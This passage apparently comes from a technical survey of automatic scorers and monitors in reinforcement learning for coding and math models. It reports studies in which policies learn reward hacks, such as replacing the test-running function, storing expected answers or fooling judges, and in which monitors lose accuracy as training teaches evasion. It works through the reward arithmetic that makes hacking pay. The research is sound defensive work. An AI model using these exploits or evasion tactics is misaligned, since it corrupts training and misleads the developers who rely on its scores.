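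| Qwen3-4B | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with the new tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The gain over TACO's tests is 2.5 points for a single attempt and 7.6 points, or eight problems, for ten attempts. With one training run per set of tests and so few problems, chance could explain a good part of the gain. The experiment also can't show that rejecting wrong programs caused it, because TACO's tests rejected more correct programs too.

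Liu and colleagues ran a larger comparison on software repairs. They strengthened the tests for tasks where a plausible wrong patch had passed. The gold patch still had to pass, and every new check had to follow from the issue or from the project's established behaviour. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones, and measured each trained model's solve rate on 483 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

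The policy trained with stronger tests scored 59.1% after 200 steps, while the policy trained with the original tests never scored above 55.5% through step 350. A task counted as mastered once all eight rollouts in its group passed, and it was not used in training again. By step 250, the policy with the original tests had mastered 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% for the policy with the stronger tests. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent mastery under the original tests was false.

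Removing mastered tasks may also explain part of the difference in scores. When eight wrong or incomplete patches pass, the task is removed from training before the policy has learned to solve it. Weak tests can therefore slow learning even if the policy never learns a repeatable exploit. Running the same comparison without removing any tasks would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

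The selection of tasks probably matters too. Every task in this comparison had tests known to accept a wrong patch, while in the MBPP experiment the false positives came mainly from a subset of the problems. Stronger tests therefore had more false positives to correct in this comparison.

The MBPP result is statistically more reliable, because most comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* use a single run, and Liu and colleagues also used the SWE-bench Verified tasks to choose among versions of their models. But the MBPP result comes from short programs and a small model, so it doesn't rule out a gain of several points on long repairs whose tests are known to be weak.

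## Monitoring a scorer during training

A scorer's error rates depend on the outputs it grades, and training changes those outputs at every step. Error rates measured before training are therefore based on outputs that the policy may soon stop producing.

### How the error rate drifts

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how much a judge's accuracy depends on which model's work it grades. They had 14 open models and GPT-4o solve problems, then had each model judge the solutions without a reference answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so both sets of errors came from the same problems.

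Even if the judge accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its Youden index J would be at most 0.17, so the rewards for correct and wrong solutions would differ little.

Stronger models' mistakes are harder to see. Weaker models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while stronger models are more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

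False negatives also become more common as tasks get harder. The judges tended to solve each problem themselves and compare answers, and their own solutions to hard problems were often wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. A developer who gives a policy harder tasks as it improves may therefore see more correct work rejected.

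Zhou and colleagues compared different models and didn't train any, so their result doesn't show how far a judge's accuracy would fall during one training run. For scorers that have a reference answer, Gupta and Joshi treat such a fall as a hypothesis, but they cite a training run that used the policy's most common answer to each question as the answer key. In that run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

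### Running a held-out scorer

The basic way to detect drift is to run a held-out scorer, which measures the policy but is never used to reward it. At regular intervals, the developer has the current policy attempt a fixed set of tasks outside the training data, then runs both the training scorer and the held-out scorer on those attempts. If the scorers graded different attempts, a gap between them could come from the tasks. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same 300 prompts in each domain for every check by their panel.

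Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at each check, and the training scorer's reward rises from 0.40 to 0.70 while the held-out score stays at 0.45.

| Attempts accepted, out of 1,000 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Training scorer | 400 | 700 |
| Held-out scorer | 450 | 450 |

By the end, at least 250 of the 700 rewarded attempts (36%) fail the held-out scorer. The held-out score hasn't improved as reward has risen, so the developer shouldn't count the higher reward as progress. The policy may have learned an exploit, or just a format that the training scorer requires, or the held-out scorer may be wrongly rejecting a new kind of correct answer. The quickest way to find the cause is to read some of the 250 attempts.

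The flat score also doesn't prove that the policy is as good as it was. Suppose all 450 attempts the held-out scorer accepted at the start were correct. Of the 450 it accepted at the end, 200 could contain an exploit that both scorers accept. The true success rate would then have fallen from 45% to 25% with no change in the held-out score. A shared blind spot can also make both scores rise without real improvement. In the second-largest-number task, a second test suite adds no protection against the faulty sorting program if neither suite includes a list with a repeated number.

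Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger "gold" judge used to check them. The held-out scorer should therefore be one that is likely to make different mistakes from the training scorer, so a second judge from the same model family is a poor choice. Someone should also read a sample of the attempts that both scorers accept. When frontier judges cost too much to run at every check, the self-internalization gap is a cheaper signal of when to stop training.

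Small changes in the held-out score may be due to chance. With 300 independent attempts and a score near 45%, two checks of an unchanged policy can easily differ by up to 8 points. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest held-out score also puts some optimization pressure on the held-out scorer, so the final result should come from a new set of tasks or a different scorer.

A rising held-out score doesn't prove that the reward is sound either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition set, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model may have already seen the older problems.

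### Penalizing or excluding flagged attempts

A held-out scorer can reveal a problem but doesn't correct it. Developers can also use a monitor that checks each rollout for reward hacking during training. *Steering RL Training* compares two ways to handle rollouts that the monitor flags in the LeetCode environment, where the policy can replace the function that runs the tests. One is to subtract a penalty from the rollout's reward, equal to the reward for a correct answer. The other, called screening, excludes the rollout from the update.

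They tested each method with several monitors and ran each combination three times. One monitor used the real tests and identified every hack. Two others used the first monitor's labels with some flipped at random, which lowered their accuracy to 90% and 70%. They also tried a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge.

| Monitor | With a penalty | With exclusion |
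|---|---|---|
| Real tests | About 0% hacks | 0.9% hacks |
| Probe | 0% hacks | Hacking took over in one of three runs |
| Judge | Still gave protection | Hacking took over in two of three runs |

With the perfect monitor, both methods nearly eliminated hacking, compared with a rate of 79% without intervention. The policies also solved more problems honestly than a policy trained without the flaw, though the researchers don't know why.

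Hacking rose slightly even when exclusion removed every hack, because some correct answers also replaced the test function. These answers weren't counted as hacks and still earned rewards, so training continued to reinforce replacing the function.

The final policy solved more problems honestly when the monitor was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.83 for exclusion and 0.75 for penalties. At equal monitor accuracy, policies trained with exclusion solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3), a noticeable difference given that the untrained model solved only about 12% of the test set. Wrongly penalizing an answer discourages good code, while wrongly excluding it only reduces the training data.

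However, exclusion prevented hacking less reliably than a penalty. Across all the monitors, the final hacking rate exceeded 20% in four runs with exclusion and one with a penalty.

The failed penalty run had a monitor that was 90% accurate. In this environment, a correct answer earns 3 points and correct formatting earns 0.5. A hack that the monitor catches loses 3 points and keeps 0.5, while a missed one keeps all 3.5. The average reward for a hack is therefore

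$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An ordinary wrong answer earns only 0.5, so hacking still earns more reward than failing. To make hacking worse than failing, the penalty must exceed c/r, where c is the reward for a correct answer and r is the share of hacks the monitor catches. Here c/r is 3.33. A penalty of 4 would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but it would also punish wrongly flagged honest answers more severely.

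The danger is greatest on hard tasks. If a share p of a policy's honest attempts succeed, those attempts earn an average of 0.5 + 3p, ignoring honest answers flagged by mistake. With the original penalty, hacks earn more than this whenever p is below 10%.

Excluding flagged answers from training can fail because it removes too much data. In one run, the judge became less accurate as the policy's answers grew longer, and it flagged nearly all of them. The few hacks it missed then made up almost all of the remaining training data.

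A monitor can also become less accurate during training. The judge identified hacks with 67% accuracy before training and about 50% during it. In runs where hacking took over, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first and last ten steps, though there were too few such runs to establish the cause. Training against a monitor can teach a model to avoid detection. Once a monitor's flags affect training, the monitor is part of the reward, and the developer needs a separate scorer, kept out of training, to check the result.

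Overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a monitor would prevent hacking. The probe was only about 80% accurate during the penalty runs, but it worked better than the 90%-accurate monitor. The judge also did better than its accuracy suggested, because it caught about 85% to 95% of the hacks and most of its mistakes were false alarms.

### Correcting for random errors

A developer can use either of the two corrections by Cai and colleagues to adjust for the scorer's known error rates instead of judging individual rollouts. The backward correction subtracts ρ⁺ from each reward and divides by J. If the false positive rate is 10% and the false negative rate is 20%, an accepted answer gets 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. The scorer accepts correct answers 80% of the time, so their average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, while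 the average for wrong answers is 0.

The forward correction, which uses only the false negative rate, gives every accepted answer a weight of ρ⁻ and every rejected one a weight of ρ⁻ − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. Correct answers then have an average weight of 0, and wrong ones have an average weight of −0.7. On average, training makes the wrong answers less likely, which makes the correct ones more likely. The forward correction is more stable because it doesn't divide by a number that shrinks as the error rates grow.

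Standard GRPO cancels both corrections because it normalizes rewards within each group, which undoes any rescaling of a reward with only two values. If only one answer in a group of eight is accepted, its advantage is +2.65 whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.29 and −0.14. Cai and colleagues therefore put the corrected values directly into the update, without dividing them by the group's standard deviation.

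With a real rule-based mathematics checker, the forward correction raised the average score on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points across the four trained models. Rewarding answers that the checker rejected but a small judge then approved, without correcting the update, gave three of the four models lower averages than using the checker alone.

The researchers also tested a scorer whose false negatives depended on the answer's format. It rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in risky ones, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in both. Training without a correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. This suggests that the corrections can tolerate some systematic false negatives, but the experiment didn't test false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

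The earlier example of a program that stores the expected answers shows why such an exploit is different. Suppose both error rates are 5%, and all the false positives come from this exploit, which the scorer always accepts. After the backward correction, a correct program earns 1 on average, while the exploit earns 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, every time. The forward correction gives the exploit a weight of +0.05 every time, while correct programs average 0. Both corrections still favour the exploit over correct programs because they adjust for how often the scorer accepts wrong answers on average, and it accepts the exploit every time. The measured error rates also become outdated as the exploit spreads.

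The paper's appendix describes this problem as a leftover covariance, the part of the update that remains when the scorer's errors correlate with particular features of the output. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against an exploitable false positive. They also cite an experiment in which the forward correction, even with the true error rates, failed on wrong reference answers that matched the model's own mistakes.

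### Which remedies suit which errors

Gupta and Joshi compare the main remedies by the errors on which researchers have tested them. The table condenses their comparison.

| Remedy | Tested against | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the update | Random errors and format-related rejections | Needs estimates of the error rates |
| Use a stronger scorer | Rejected correct answers and exploited judges | Small gains, and its own false positives often go unreported |
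| Train the judge on known exploits | Empty answers and similar tricks | Few combinations of policy and judge |
| Add a check for one exploit | Listing names in the train puzzles, for example | Works only for that kind of task |
| Repair the data or tests | Wrong labels, weak tests and hacks in fine-tuning data | Covers only what someone audits |
| Harden the environment | Tampering and other scorer exploits | Mostly tested in evaluation |
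| Use a trusted scorer on some steps | Plateaus and collapse | Needed on 10% to 50% of steps |
| Detect hacks during training | The start of hacking and rewritten tests | Often needs access to the model's internals |
| Combine several judges | Shared errors | Not tested in training |

No single remedy has worked against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of the survey's 58 studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The LeetCode experiments and the repairs that Lu and colleagues made during training, which the survey doesn't include, also cover only small models and short programs.

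A scorer that is more accurate on a fixed test set may be little better for training. Gupta and Joshi report that the judge xVerify was far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Training a judge on known exploits can help more. In one study, this prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but a new search still found short strings that made the retrained judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers.

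### Applying a reporting protocol to a test suite

Gupta and Joshi also propose a list of what researchers should report when they train with an automatic scorer. The table applies this list to a hypothetical developer who wants to train a coding agent using the test suite from a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks.

| Theme | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Scorer | The version of the tests and container, how the scorer treats crashes and timeouts, and which separate scorer evaluates the final model |
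| Scorer errors | False positive and false negative rates on the agent's own patches at the start and end of training, with intervals, and whether the errors share a pattern |
| Training | The held-out score beside the reward, results for the final and best checkpoints, success in one attempt and in several, and variation between runs |
| Evaluation | Results for more than one model family, runs with random and format-only rewards, tasks newer than the models, and results for each kind of task |
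| Data | An audit of the gold patches, a check that fine-tuning examples are truly correct, and the scorer's verdicts and code |

The protocol also covers rewards without a reference answer, which doesn't apply here. It warns against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign of healthy training.

For the error rates, suppose engineers review 200 of the agent's patches before training and another 200 after 300 steps.

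| | Before training | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 80 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Correct patches that the tests reject | 8 (10%) | 6 (5%) |
| Wrong patches that the tests accept | 6 of 120 (5%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Youden index J | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Average reward | 39% | 69% |

The agent has improved by 20 points, but its reward has risen by 30. The false positive rate has a 95% interval of about 2% to 11% before training and 21% to 41% after, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. An audit before training would have found only the initial 5% rate.

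The protocol doesn't set a limit for any of these figures. J is still well above zero, and the theory for random errors would predict further progress. What the developer does next should depend on what the 24 accepted wrong patches have in common. If they contain 24 unrelated bugs, as in the MBPP experiment, training can probably continue while someone strengthens the tests. If 20 of them use the same trick, the developer should stop training and repair the scorer, because each further training step is likely to make the trick more common.

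The protocol also has gaps for this suite. It includes adversarial tests of language-model scorers but not of unit tests, and it has no check of whether the agent can reach the test files or the project's later history. Most of the training studies it is based on used mathematics tasks, where the policy only writes an answer. For a coding agent, the developer should also test the unit tests adversarially and check that the scorer runs in a separate workspace.
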